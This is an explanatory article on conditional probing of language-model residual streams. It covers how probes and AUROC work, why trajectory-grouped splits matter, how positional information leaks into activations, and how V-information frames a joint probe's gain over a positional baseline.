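# Conditional probing: testing whether a residual-stream probe adds information beyond position

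## What is a residual-stream probe, and how can position mislead it?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. The property can be almost anything that has labels, such as a word's part of speech, whether a chain of reasoning will end in the right answer, or whether one step of an agent's work depends on an earlier step. Training adjusts only the probe. If the probe predicts the property well on text it wasn't trained on, researchers take this as evidence that the activations carry information about the property.

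We can learn very little from the inference, even when it is correct. Many properties depend on where in a text, or at which step of a task, the researcher took the activation. Activations also carry information about position, so a probe can score well by detecting only position. Conditional probing, which John Hewitt and three co-authors introduced in 2021, tests for this problem.

### The residual stream

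Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the original embedding of the token plus the output of every layer so far. Leaving out some rescaling, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) writes the work of layer ℓ as two additions:

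u = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = u + MLP(u)

Here h(ℓ−1) is the vector that enters the layer and h(ℓ) is the vector that leaves it. Each vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

Position can therefore enter the residual stream early and persist. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) follows the standard description, in which a token's residual stream starts as the sum of an embedding for the token's identity and an embedding for its place in the sequence. Llama and Qwen models have no separate position embedding and bring position in through attention instead, but researchers can recover position from Qwen activations too, as a measurement below shows.

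### Collecting activations and training the probe

A researcher runs text through the model and copies the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token. Many studies choose the last token of the input. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains. Other studies choose different tokens to suit their questions. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, study an agent that calls external software tools and take the vector at the token that ends each call, averaged over seven layers. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, take a vector at every token of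 a model's written-out reasoning, at three late layers.

Each vector also needs a label. Mehrafarin and Konstas paste a saved vector into a second run, in which the model must answer the same question immediately, and label the vector positive if that run produces the correct answer. In other studies, the labels come from human annotators, another language model or a rule applied to the text.

The usual probe is logistic regression. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) gives the bare form, a weighted sum followed by a squashing function. With the constant term that most studies add, it is

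p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The vector h is the activation, w holds one weight per entry of h, b is a constant, and p is the predicted probability that the label is positive. Training looks for the w and b that minimize the average of −log(probability given to the correct label) plus a penalty on the squared weights. The penalty is there because a linear classifier with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels, including random ones. Sun and Kazakov have 1,129 examples and an input of 10,240 numbers, which they form by joining the vectors of two tool calls. Both studies also rescale every entry of the vector, using means and standard deviations from the training data only.

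Researchers keep the probe this simple on purpose, because a large network could succeed by working out the property for itself from other information in the activations. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) argues that if a low-capacity probe succeeds, the property is present in an easily accessible form, often close to linear.

### Scoring on held-out data

A probe's score on its training data is almost useless for judging how well it works, so the scores that matter come from held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit the probe. In *Intention Collapse* (2026), nine probes across three models and three question sets scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on their training examples, but only between 0.56 and 0.86 on test examples, where 0.5 is chance.

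Those figures are AUROC values. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but there is an equivalent definition that is easier to work with, and Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, use it: the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. By convention a tie counts as half. Take six held-out examples, three positive and three negative, with these probe outputs:

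| Label | Scores |
|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 |
| Negative | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 |

Three positives and three negatives form nine positive-negative pairs. The positive at 0.9 scores higher than all three negatives, which gives 3 points. The positive at 0.7 ties with one negative and scores higher than the other two, which gives 2.5. The positive at 0.4 scores lower than the negative at 0.7 and higher than the other two, which gives 2. The total is 7.5 out of 9, so the AUROC is 0.83.

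AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave the 0.83 unchanged, and there is no need to choose a cut-off between "positive" and "negative". It is also useful when one class is much larger than the other. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's data for Llama 3.1 8B, only 17% of the vectors are positive on average, so a classifier that labels everything negative would be right 83% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because every pair would tie.

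### Why a trajectory must stay on one side of the split

A trajectory is one complete agent run or reasoning trace. It can supply dozens or hundreds of examples, which resemble each other because they share a question, a vocabulary and a history, and because attention carries information from earlier text into later vectors.

If the label is whether a trajectory ends in success, every step of that trajectory has the same label. If a researcher splits the steps at random, steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 of a trajectory may land in the training data and step 3 in the test data. The probe can then get step 3 right because its vector resembles those of its four neighbours, whose label the probe has already fitted. This doesn't help on a new trajectory. Labels that change during a trajectory cause a milder form of the problem, since adjacent steps usually have the same label.

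The remedy is to split the data by trajectory. Mehrafarin and Konstas divide the questions into five groups and score each group with a probe fitted on the other four, so no probe is scored on a chain it was trained on. Sun and Kazakov hold out one trajectory at a time, repeating this 105 times. Li and colleagues divide 80 agent trajectories into 48 for training, 12 for validation and 20 for testing.

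An ungrouped split sometimes inflates the score only slightly. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which probes the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, groups its examples by question and finds that ungrouped splits change the results by at most two percentage points. But measuring the leak requires running the grouped split, and then there is no reason to report the ungrouped score.

### How position alone produces a high score

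Grouped splits give no protection against position. An invented case shows why. A coding agent makes 100 runs of ten steps each, looking for the file that contains a bug. At every step the label is positive if the agent has already opened that file. Opening it takes time, so positives pile up towards the end:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
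| Positive runs out of 100 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 70 | 85 | 95 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose the activations encode only whether a step is early or late, not whether the agent has opened the file. Along one direction, the vector has the value −1 in steps 1 to 5 and +1 in steps 6 to 10. The examples are 10% positive in the first half and 90% positive in the second. Logistic regression without a penalty will put a weight of about 2.2 on that direction, which gives p = 0.1 for every early step and p = 0.9 for every late one.

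The 500 positives and 500 negatives form 250,000 pairs. In 202,500 of them, the positive is late and the negative early, so the positive scores higher. In 45,000, both come from the same half and tie, and each tie counts as half, which adds 22,500. In the remaining 2,500, the positive is early and the negative late, so the positive scores lower. The AUROC is (202,500 + 22,500) / 250,000 = 0.90. If the activations encoded the exact step number and the probe ranked examples by it, the same calculation over the table would give 0.96.

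New runs of the same agent would follow the same pattern, so the probe would score about as well on held-out trajectories. But its output would not show what happened in a particular run. At step 5, 30 of the 100 runs have found the file, and the probe assigns all 100 the same number.

Both ingredients of this case occur in real models. On the activation side, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, cut reasoning traces into ten equal stretches and trained linear probes to predict from one token's vector which stretch it came from. Across three small models, two of them from the Qwen3 family, the probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The average miss was only between one and two stretches, so the probes could still tell early tokens from late ones. Accuracy fell on traces longer than 16,000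 tokens. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that the probes may be detecting token position and typical trace length rather than real progress towards an answer. Either kind of information could confound a probe trained to detect something else.

Labels can also depend on position. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) sorted pieces of mathematical reasoning into eight kinds, such as recalling a formula, doing arithmetic and stating the final answer. A classifier using only position reached an average AUROC between 0.71 and 0.75, depending on the model. Their probes on activations reached 0.94 and 0.90 for two of the models, but without the position-only results, a reader would have compared those scores with the chance level of 0.5. Mehrafarin and Konstas note that vectors from early in a chain of reasoning get the positive label more often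 than late ones, so a probe could reach a high AUROC by inferring position.

### What a high score leaves open

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.96. We can ask whether the property is readable from the activations, whether the activations carry information about it beyond what position provides, and whether the model uses it. People often conflate these questions, but the answers can differ.

Readability, the weakest claim, means that a simple function of the vector predicts the label. A high score on held-out trajectories is good evidence for it. The invented agent's activations meet this standard because they can be used to predict the label well on a new run. They fail the test of readability beyond position, which would require them to help separate the 30 successful runs from the 70 others at step 5, or to make similar distinctions at other steps.

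*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) states that probes test whether information is represented, regardless of whether the model uses it. To show use, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Ruling out position as an explanation for a probe's score doesn't show use either. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the first reasoning step predicted whether a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.787 (on 89 examples, with a wide interval of 0.634 to 0.840). Every example came from step 1, so the step number cannot explain the score, yet the paper's subtitle calls the signal "Diagnostic, Not Causal".

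A probe may read a property that the model did not compute. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) probed a small Gemma model for positive or negative sentiment. The probe classified every held-out example correctly at layer 0, the raw embedding, before any attention or MLP had run.

How much it matters whether the model uses the information a probe finds depends on the probe's purpose. *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt's blog post about the method, argues that easily extracted information is of interest even if the model ignores it, because other systems may build on the same activations. Someone who wants to monitor an agent through its activations can take the same view, and needs to show that the probe can read information beyond what position provides. Someone making a claim about how the model reasons also needs evidence that the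 model uses that information.

Conditional probing tests whether activations add information beyond position by comparing two probes of the same kind. The positional baseline receives only features such as the step number and the length of the trajectory. The joint probe receives those features and the activations. If the joint probe scores higher on held-out trajectories, the activations provided information that a probe of that kind did not get from the positional features alone.

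## What does a conditional probe measure?

Researchers were already comparing probes with baselines before 2021. They trained one probe on the activations and another on something simpler, then subtracted the second score from the first. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, call the result baselined probing performance. With R for the activations and B for the baseline, the baselined difference is

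Perf(R) − Perf(B)

Perf is a probe's score on held-out data, on any measure where higher is better. In the 2021 experiments, the baseline B was the embedding of a single word, before the model had combined it with the rest of the sentence. The test for a residual-stream probe uses positional features as B instead, and the calculation is the same.

The baselined difference shows which input is more useful on its own, but it misleads when R and B carry different parts of the answer. *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives a constructed example in which the task is to label each word's part of speech in a sentence that uses "record" as both a noun and a verb. A probe on single-word embeddings labels 75% of the words correctly, but must get one "record" wrong because both have the same embedding. The second representation encodes the part of speech only for words that don't have their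 most common one, and is a vector of zeros for all the others. A probe on it labels 25% correctly. The baselined difference is −50 percentage points, so a researcher might conclude that the second representation is worthless, although it gives the part of speech for the words that the embedding probe gets wrong.

The remedy is to give the baseline to both probes. The conditional contribution is

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

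where [B; R] is one long vector, the numbers in B followed by the numbers in R, and 0 is a vector of zeros as long as R. In the part-of-speech example the joint probe gets every word right, and the conditional contribution is +25 points.

The zeros make both probes' inputs the same length, so the probes can come from the same family. Hewitt and colleagues note that any constant will do, and that one can also leave the slot out and train the second probe on B alone. A logistic regression probe, for example, computes w_B·B + w_R·R + b before the sigmoid. If R is replaced by a constant vector c, w_R·c is the same for every example, so it only shifts b and can't help tell positives from negatives.

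### V-entropy and V-information

The subtraction works with accuracy, AUROC or any other score. It has a precise meaning when Perf is the negative of the log loss. Log loss is −log(probability given to the correct label), which logistic regression minimizes in training. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.9 gives 0.15 bits and 0.01 gives 6.6 bits.

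The theory comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, who define uncertainty relative to a set of permitted predictors, V. For probing, V is the probe family, such as all linear classifiers. Their definition had a single input, and Hewitt and colleagues extended it to several. The V-entropy of a label Y given B is

H_V(Y | B) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(b, 0)[y] ]

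f(b, 0)[y] is the probability that probe f gives to the correct label y when its inputs are b and the constant 0. E is the average over the population of examples, and inf (infimum) is the lowest value that this average can reach or get arbitrarily close to. H_V(Y | B) is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who has B and can only use probes in V. Replacing the zeros with the real activations r gives H_V(Y | B, R). Using constants for both inputs gives H_V(Y), the uncertainty without B or R.

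V-information is the drop in V-entropy when an input becomes available:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Conditional V-information is the drop when B was available already:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

A probing experiment estimates these quantities. Training approximates the infimum by searching V for a probe with low log loss, and the held-out examples serve as a sample of the population. The log loss of the probe on [B; 0] estimates H_V(Y | B), and the log loss of the joint probe estimates H_V(Y | B, R). If Perf is negative log loss, the conditional contribution estimates I_V(R → Y | B), whereas the baselined difference estimates I_V(R → Y) − I_V(B → Y).

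Xu and colleagues also bound the error of such estimates. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is looser for richer probe families. It assumes that examples are drawn independently from the population, but steps from the same trajectory are not independent, so an estimate from an agent dataset is less reliable than the number of examples suggests.

### Why the population value cannot be negative

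Conditional V-information is never negative if V satisfies a condition called optional ignorance. For any probe in V and any fixed values of some of its inputs, V must also contain a probe that ignores those inputs and always gives the outputs the first probe gives at the fixed values.

Logistic regression satisfies this requirement, because setting the weights on R to zero removes R from the calculation. So does an ordinary feed-forward network, as long as training can set weights in its first layer to zero. Hewitt and colleagues give a network with a frozen, random first layer as an example of a family that fails. That layer mixes the inputs before they reach any trainable weights, so training can't discard one input and keep the other.

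The proof takes two steps. Let V₀ be the set of probes in V that ignore R. Then

H_V(Y | B) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(b, 0)[y] ]

= inf over f in V₀ of E[ −log₂ f(b, r)[y] ]

≥ inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(b, r)[y] ] = H_V(Y | B, R)

The second line follows from optional ignorance, which means that for every probe that receives zeros, V₀ contains one that receives the real activations and produces the same outputs. The third line is the lowest value over all of V, which includes V₀, so it can't be higher than the lowest value over V₀ alone. The joint probe therefore does at least as well as the baseline probe in the population, because it can reproduce the baseline probe's predictions.

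The same definitions show how the two subtractions are related. Subtract the baselined difference from the conditional contribution and the term H_V(Y | B) cancels:

I_V(R → Y | B) − [ I_V(R → Y) − I_V(B → Y) ] = H_V(Y | R) − H_V(Y | B, R) = I_V(B → Y | R)

The right-hand side is what the baseline adds beyond the activations, and this amount can't be negative either. So the conditional contribution is at least as large as the baselined difference, and the gap between them is the usable information that B has and R lacks. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) derives the same ordering for probes that predict a continuous quantity.

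These guarantees don't hold for single examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses pointwise V-information, which is the same subtraction for one example, and notes that it can be negative. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip, and a probe gives probability 0.9 to its guess and is right 90% of the time. The log loss falls from 1 bit to 0.15 when the guess is correct, a gain of 0.85 bits, and rises to 3.32 when it is wrong, a gain of −2.32 bits. The average gain is still 0.53 bits. The guarantees don't hold for estimates from finite data either, because a trained probe may fail to ignore a useless input.

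### An example in bits and in AUROC

Let the label Y be a fair coin flip, with heads as the positive class. In 90% of cases, B is +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and R is 0. In the other 10%, R takes the same values for heads and tails, and B is 0. V is the set of logistic regression probes.

A probe on B alone can put a very large weight on B, so its log loss approaches 0 wherever B reveals the result. Where B is 0, the probe can only output 0.5, and its log loss is 1 bit. This happens in 10% of cases, so H_V(Y | B) is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bits. By the same reasoning, H_V(Y | R) is 0.9 bits. One of the two inputs always reveals the result, so a joint probe with large weights on both can bring the log loss arbitrarily close to 0.

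AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random head above a random tail, with ties counting half. The probe on B scores a revealed head above 0.5, a revealed tail below 0.5, and an unrevealed flip at 0.5, so it ranks a pair correctly if B reveals at least one of the two flips. The pair ties only if B reveals neither, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.99 + 0.01/2 = 0.995. For the probe on R, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs tie, so the AUROC is 0.19 + 0.81/2 = 0.595.

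| | Log loss (bits) | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on B | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Probe on R | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.595 |
| Joint probe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Baselined difference | −0.8 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Conditional contribution | +0.1 | +0.05 | +0.005 |

Lower log loss is better, so the two differences in that column have their signs reversed.

The baselined difference is heavily negative on every measure, even though R resolves every case that B leaves uncertain. The conditional contribution is positive on every measure, but its size varies. R removes all the remaining uncertainty when we measure in bits, but the same improvement is half a percentage point in AUROC, which a reader could easily dismiss as noise.

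This happens because a probe whose inputs leave a share u of the flips unrevealed has a log loss of u bits but an AUROC of 1 − u²/2. As u shrinks, the AUROC's distance from 1 shrinks much faster than the log loss. The next table keeps R's contribution fixed at 10% of the flips, none of which B reveals, and changes only how much B reveals.

| Share revealed by B | Gain in bits | AUROC, B alone | AUROC, joint | Gain in AUROC |
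|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.595 | 0.095 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.045 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.005 |

An extra 0.1 bits corresponds to an AUROC increase nineteen times as large at the top of the table as at the bottom. This matters because position can be a strong baseline. In the invented coding agent's runs, the step number alone gave an AUROC of 0.96, so a joint probe could have added at most 0.04.

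A difference in AUROC is therefore not an estimate of conditional V-information, and no general formula converts one into the other. Unlike conditional V-information, the difference can also be negative. V always contains a joint probe that ranks examples at least as well as the baseline probe, but training minimizes log loss, and in a restricted family the probe with the lowest log loss may rank examples worse than the baseline does. Comparing AUROCs is still a reasonable way to test whether the activations improve the ranking. A researcher who wants to report bits has to compute the log loss as well.

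### Why not use mutual information?

Shannon's mutual information also measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and V-information equals it when V contains every possible function. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had proposed mutual information as the goal of probing a year earlier. They argued that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex, because a weaker probe gives a looser estimate of the information in the activations.

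By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, no computation on a variable can increase its mutual information with anything else. A language model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about a label than the text does. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations don't contain less either, since one could in principle recover the sentence from them. Pimentel and colleagues conclude from this that the activations of BERT, an early transformer, contain just as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, and they question whether probing for it makes sense.

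Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate. A program that gives each sentence its own serial number would match BERT on this measure, but nobody would call the serial numbers a representation of grammar. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the message's topic as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. The encrypted version is nearly useless to a reader with realistic computing power. V-information counts only what the functions in V can extract, so decrypting a message increases it. The layers of a language model can also increase it by making a property easier to extract.

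Pimentel and colleagues define the gain of an activation R over a baseline c(R), where c removes the context and keeps only the word. Since c(R) is computed from R, R contains all the information in the baseline, and the gain in information about a property Y equals the conditional mutual information I(Y; R | c(R)). With perfect probes, the baselined difference and the conditional contribution would therefore be identical. They would also be identical with position as the baseline if the residual vector determined position exactly.

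Real probes are imperfect, so their estimates can be negative even though the true quantity can't be. When Pimentel and colleagues measured part-of-speech information in eleven languages, BERT had an advantage over fastText, a set of context-free word vectors, in only five. BERT's gain ranged from +0.27 bits in Korean to −0.13 in Turkish. They attribute this to the difficulty of recovering word identity from BERT's vectors with limited training data, and call for a formal account of how easy information is to extract. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the procedure was meant to estimate a conditional quantity but was actually baselined probing, because the probes never received BERT's vectors and the baseline together. A joint probe receives the baseline directly, so it doesn't have to recover it from the activations.

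Every V-information result depends on the choice of V. Suppose B and R are independent coin flips and the label is positive when they differ. Together they determine the label, so the mutual information between R and the label, given B, is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of the two flips separates the classes. If V contains only logistic regression probes, the best one always outputs 0.5, and the conditional V-information is 0. A probe with a hidden layer could recover the full bit. Enlarging V cannot raise a V-entropy, but the conditional contribution is the difference between two V-entropies, so it can rise or fall.

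Hewitt and colleagues treat the family V as a hypothesis about the form in which a model stores a property, to be chosen for reasons outside the experiment, and they don't recommend a particular family. Pimentel also moved towards specifying the reader of the representation. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), his 2021 work with Ryan Cotterell took into account an agent's background knowledge and finite data.

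### The original case study

The method was first used to control for word identity rather than position. Earlier probing had found that part of speech was easier to read from the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, than from the second. Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested in 2019 that this might be because the first layer better preserves the word's identity. Most words have one usual part of speech, so knowing the word makes its part of speech easy to guess. Conditioning on the word's embedding gives the probe this information for both layers, so the comparison measures only what each layer adds to the embedding.

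Hewitt and colleagues trained probes for five properties of English text: coarse part-of-speech tags (17 kinds), finer English-specific tags, the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, named entities, and whether a sentence's sentiment is positive or negative. All the probes were affine functions followed by a softmax, which is logistic regression extended to more than two classes. For sentiment they averaged the vectors of all the words in the sentence. B was the model's embedding layer, which contains no context. These are the results for ELMo's two contextual layers, in bits:

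| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For coarse part of speech, conditioning cuts the gap between the layers from 0.04 bits to 0.02. The 2019 conjecture was therefore about half right. Layer 2 loses some information about context, but much of its apparent deficit came from losing information about the word.

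The effect is clearer in RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its embeddings. A probe on layer 4 alone had a log loss of 0.117 bits for coarse part of speech, against 0.161 for layer 12, so the information seemed to fade by 0.044 bits. When both probes also received the embeddings, the losses were 0.109 and 0.116, a difference of 0.007, so most of the information that faded was already in the embeddings. Conditioning also narrowed the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but left the pattern across layers unchanged for named entities and sentiment.

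Some of these numbers could not occur without estimation error. ELMo's conditional value for sentiment at layer 1 is below its baselined value, and in RoBERTa the sentiment probe on layer 4 did slightly worse with the embeddings (0.549 bits) than without them (0.545). The paper gives no uncertainty intervals, so reversals like these are the best available guide to the size of that error. They are a few thousandths of a bit, too small to account for the part-of-speech result in RoBERTa. The ELMo figures are weaker evidence on their own because they are rounded to two decimals.

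### What later work built on the method

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, changed the baseline. A high conditional contribution at layer 8 shows that layer 8 has information the embeddings lack, but the model may have computed it at layer 2 and simply passed it on. To find where the information first appears, they conditioned each layer on the one before it:

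Acc([layer i; layer i−1]) − Acc(layer i−1)

They applied this to BERT models for seven languages, using a small neural network as the probe. One task covered words used as their most common part of speech, and another covered the rest. With the embeddings as the baseline, the conditional contribution peaked on average at layer 7.3 for the first task and 7.6 for the second. The baselined difference peaked earlier, at 3.6 and 6.1, which agrees with the 2021 finding. With the previous layer as the baseline, the largest gains came at layers 2.1 and 1.3 on average, and the first three layers supplied about three quarters of the total gain. Changing the baseline changes what is measured, so a conditional contribution has little meaning unless we know the baseline B.

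Kunz and Kuhlmann's results varied a good deal between models. The first layer supplied 44% of the gain for common tags in Finnish and none of it in German or Turkish. Because of this variation, they doubt how far such probing results generalize. They also describe their measure as an estimate of conditional V-information, but they computed it from accuracy, and it would be such an estimate only if computed from log loss.

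Conditioning on the previous layer instead of subtracting its score made little difference. By the identity above, the gap between the two measures is what the previous layer adds beyond the current one. This gap is probably small because each layer adds its update to the vector it receives, so little information should be lost in a single step. The gap could be larger with a positional baseline, because a probe may not be able to recover the exact step number or trajectory length from the activations.

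*Data Checklist* (2024) uses conditional V-information to test datasets rather than activations. It conditions on chosen attributes of the text and measures how much usable information about the label remains.

Garg compares the conditional contribution with the largest it could have been. For a continuous target, if the probe predicts a mean and assumes a fixed spread, minimizing log loss is the same as minimizing squared error. The conditional contribution can then be expressed as the reduction in mean squared error divided by the target's variance, which is the gain in R², the share of variance explained. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, then tested them on data that revealed less about a hidden quantity. For one target, the gain from adding the activations to the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the most that a probe on the full input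 could add fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The activations supplied about 95% of the available improvement in both cases, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the representation got worse. Similarly, B's contribution of 0.1 bits in the coin example is small, but it is all that was left for B to explain.

Garg also ran the test on the residual stream of Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Placing a disc in Othello can flip the opponent's discs, so the state of the board depends on more than who played where. The baseline features, computed from the moves, recorded where each disc was placed but left out the flips. Linear probes predicted the state of each square. When squares were labelled black, white or empty, adding the activations to the baseline changed accuracy from 0.768 to 0.767. When they were labelled as the current player's, the opponent's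 or empty, accuracy rose from 0.808 to 0.989.

Despite the first result, the activations did contain the information. A nonlinear probe on the activations alone reached 0.89 on the black-and-white labels, while the best predictor from disc placement reached about 0.80. A linear probe could recover the information only when the labels matched the way the model encoded the board.

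## Why control for position, and which features belong in the baseline?

A baseline should contain the rival explanation that the researcher wants to rule out. That was word identity in the 2021 experiments, but for probes on reasoning traces and agent runs it is usually position. Transformer activations contain position information even when the designers didn't add it, and many labels that interest researchers depend on position.

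### How position enters the residual stream

GPT-2 and GPT-3 use learned position embeddings, one trained vector for each position, so position is in the residual stream from the start.

Llama and Qwen models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which leave the residual stream alone and act inside attention. To score how strongly the token at position m attends to the token at position n, an attention head takes the inner product of a query vector q from the first and a key vector k from the second. RoPE rotates q by an angle proportional to m and k by an angle proportional to n before the head takes the product. (A real head applies many such rotations, at different speeds.) Only the difference between the positions survives:

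⟨R(m)q, R(n)k⟩ = qᵀ R(n − m) k

The activations of a RoPE model reveal absolute position, even though the rotation between two tokens depends only on the distance between them. With 10 degrees of rotation per position, for example, the tokens at positions 50 and 48 are rotated 20 degrees relative to each other, and so are the tokens at 100 and 98.

One reason is the causal mask, the rule that a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that without the mask, attention gives the same output whatever order the other tokens come in. The mask gives each token a different number of tokens to attend to. Suppose a head gives all of them the same score. Attention weights add up to 1, so the token at index i, counting from 0, gives each of its i + 1 tokens a weight of 1/(i + 1). If the head copies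 a fixed vector v from the first token and almost nothing from the rest, it adds v/(i + 1) to the residual stream, which is half of v at the second token and a hundredth at the hundredth. The size of the update therefore depends on the position, and identifies it precisely at the start of a text but only roughly later on.

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, tested whether the causal mask is enough for a model to learn position. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model without position encodings, then trained a small neural network at each layer to predict a token's position between 0 and 1,023. At the first layer, these probes did no better than a random baseline. Within four layers they could recover position, and by the middle of the model they did about as well as probes on a model with learned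 position embeddings. The probes were most accurate near the beginning of the sequence. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the model infers how many tokens each token can attend to. To test this, they trained a model with neither a causal mask nor position encodings. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 147, against about 4 for the same design with position encodings.

More recently, *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) found the same leak in RoPE models. It measured how much of the variance in attention scores absolute position explains after accounting for the offset between the two tokens. In Llama 3.2 3B, absolute position explained an extra 30% of the variance for the first five tokens of a text and 0.3% beyond token 200, which fits the 1/(i + 1) calculation. Removing the causal mask cut the average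 effect to between 9% and 35% of its original size in three models. This only roughly separates the mask's effect from other sources, because the models were trained with the mask and removing it also changes their activations. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the remainder to position-dependent content in the residual stream. Part of that content comes from the first token, which in Llama and Mistral is always the same marker. The marker can attend only to itself, so its vector is identical in every text, as v was in the example.

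This positional information is hard to remove. Removing the single direction that best predicts position reduced the leak in Llama 3.2 1B by only 3%. The leak was about the same size on random tokens, so it doesn't depend on the text making sense. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) reports a similar result for how much each input position contributes to the next-word prediction. In four models, the contribution profiles for natural and scrambled text had correlations above 0.99.

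### Counts of words, names and characters

Activations also encode counts of units other than tokens, such as words. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* (2023), Nanda gave GPT-2 Small prompts with a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven random English words, each one to three tokens long. He trained a logistic regression probe on the residual stream after layer 3, at the last token of each word, to predict the word's position among the seven. The probe worked well for early words and less well for later ones.

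If the three word lengths are equally likely, a rule that uses only the token's position in the prompt can pick the right word 55% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Nanda did not record the probe's accuracy, so we can't compare the probe with this rule. His better evidence is a plot in which tokens at the same position but in different words get different predictions. He lists not balancing absolute position across the classes as a limitation.

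Baldwin and Newkirk, in *Probing for Emergent Relative Word Representation in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with ten words and reached 75% accuracy. They note that word index and token index are clearly correlated, but they compare the probe with random guessing (10%), not with a classifier that uses the token index. The 75% therefore doesn't show how much information the activations add beyond token position.

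In *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, an unfinished blog post, Ransome gave Qwen3-14B prompts that introduce up to six people. Linear probes on the name tokens identified each person's place in the order with 98% accuracy.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, a task that depends on the number of characters in the line so far. The paper finds that the model adds up token lengths to track the character count, and that the activations for different counts lie along curves in a low-dimensional part of the activation space. It compares the features along these curves to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* follows up on this work with open models and also finds features that are most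 active around one position and less active on either side.

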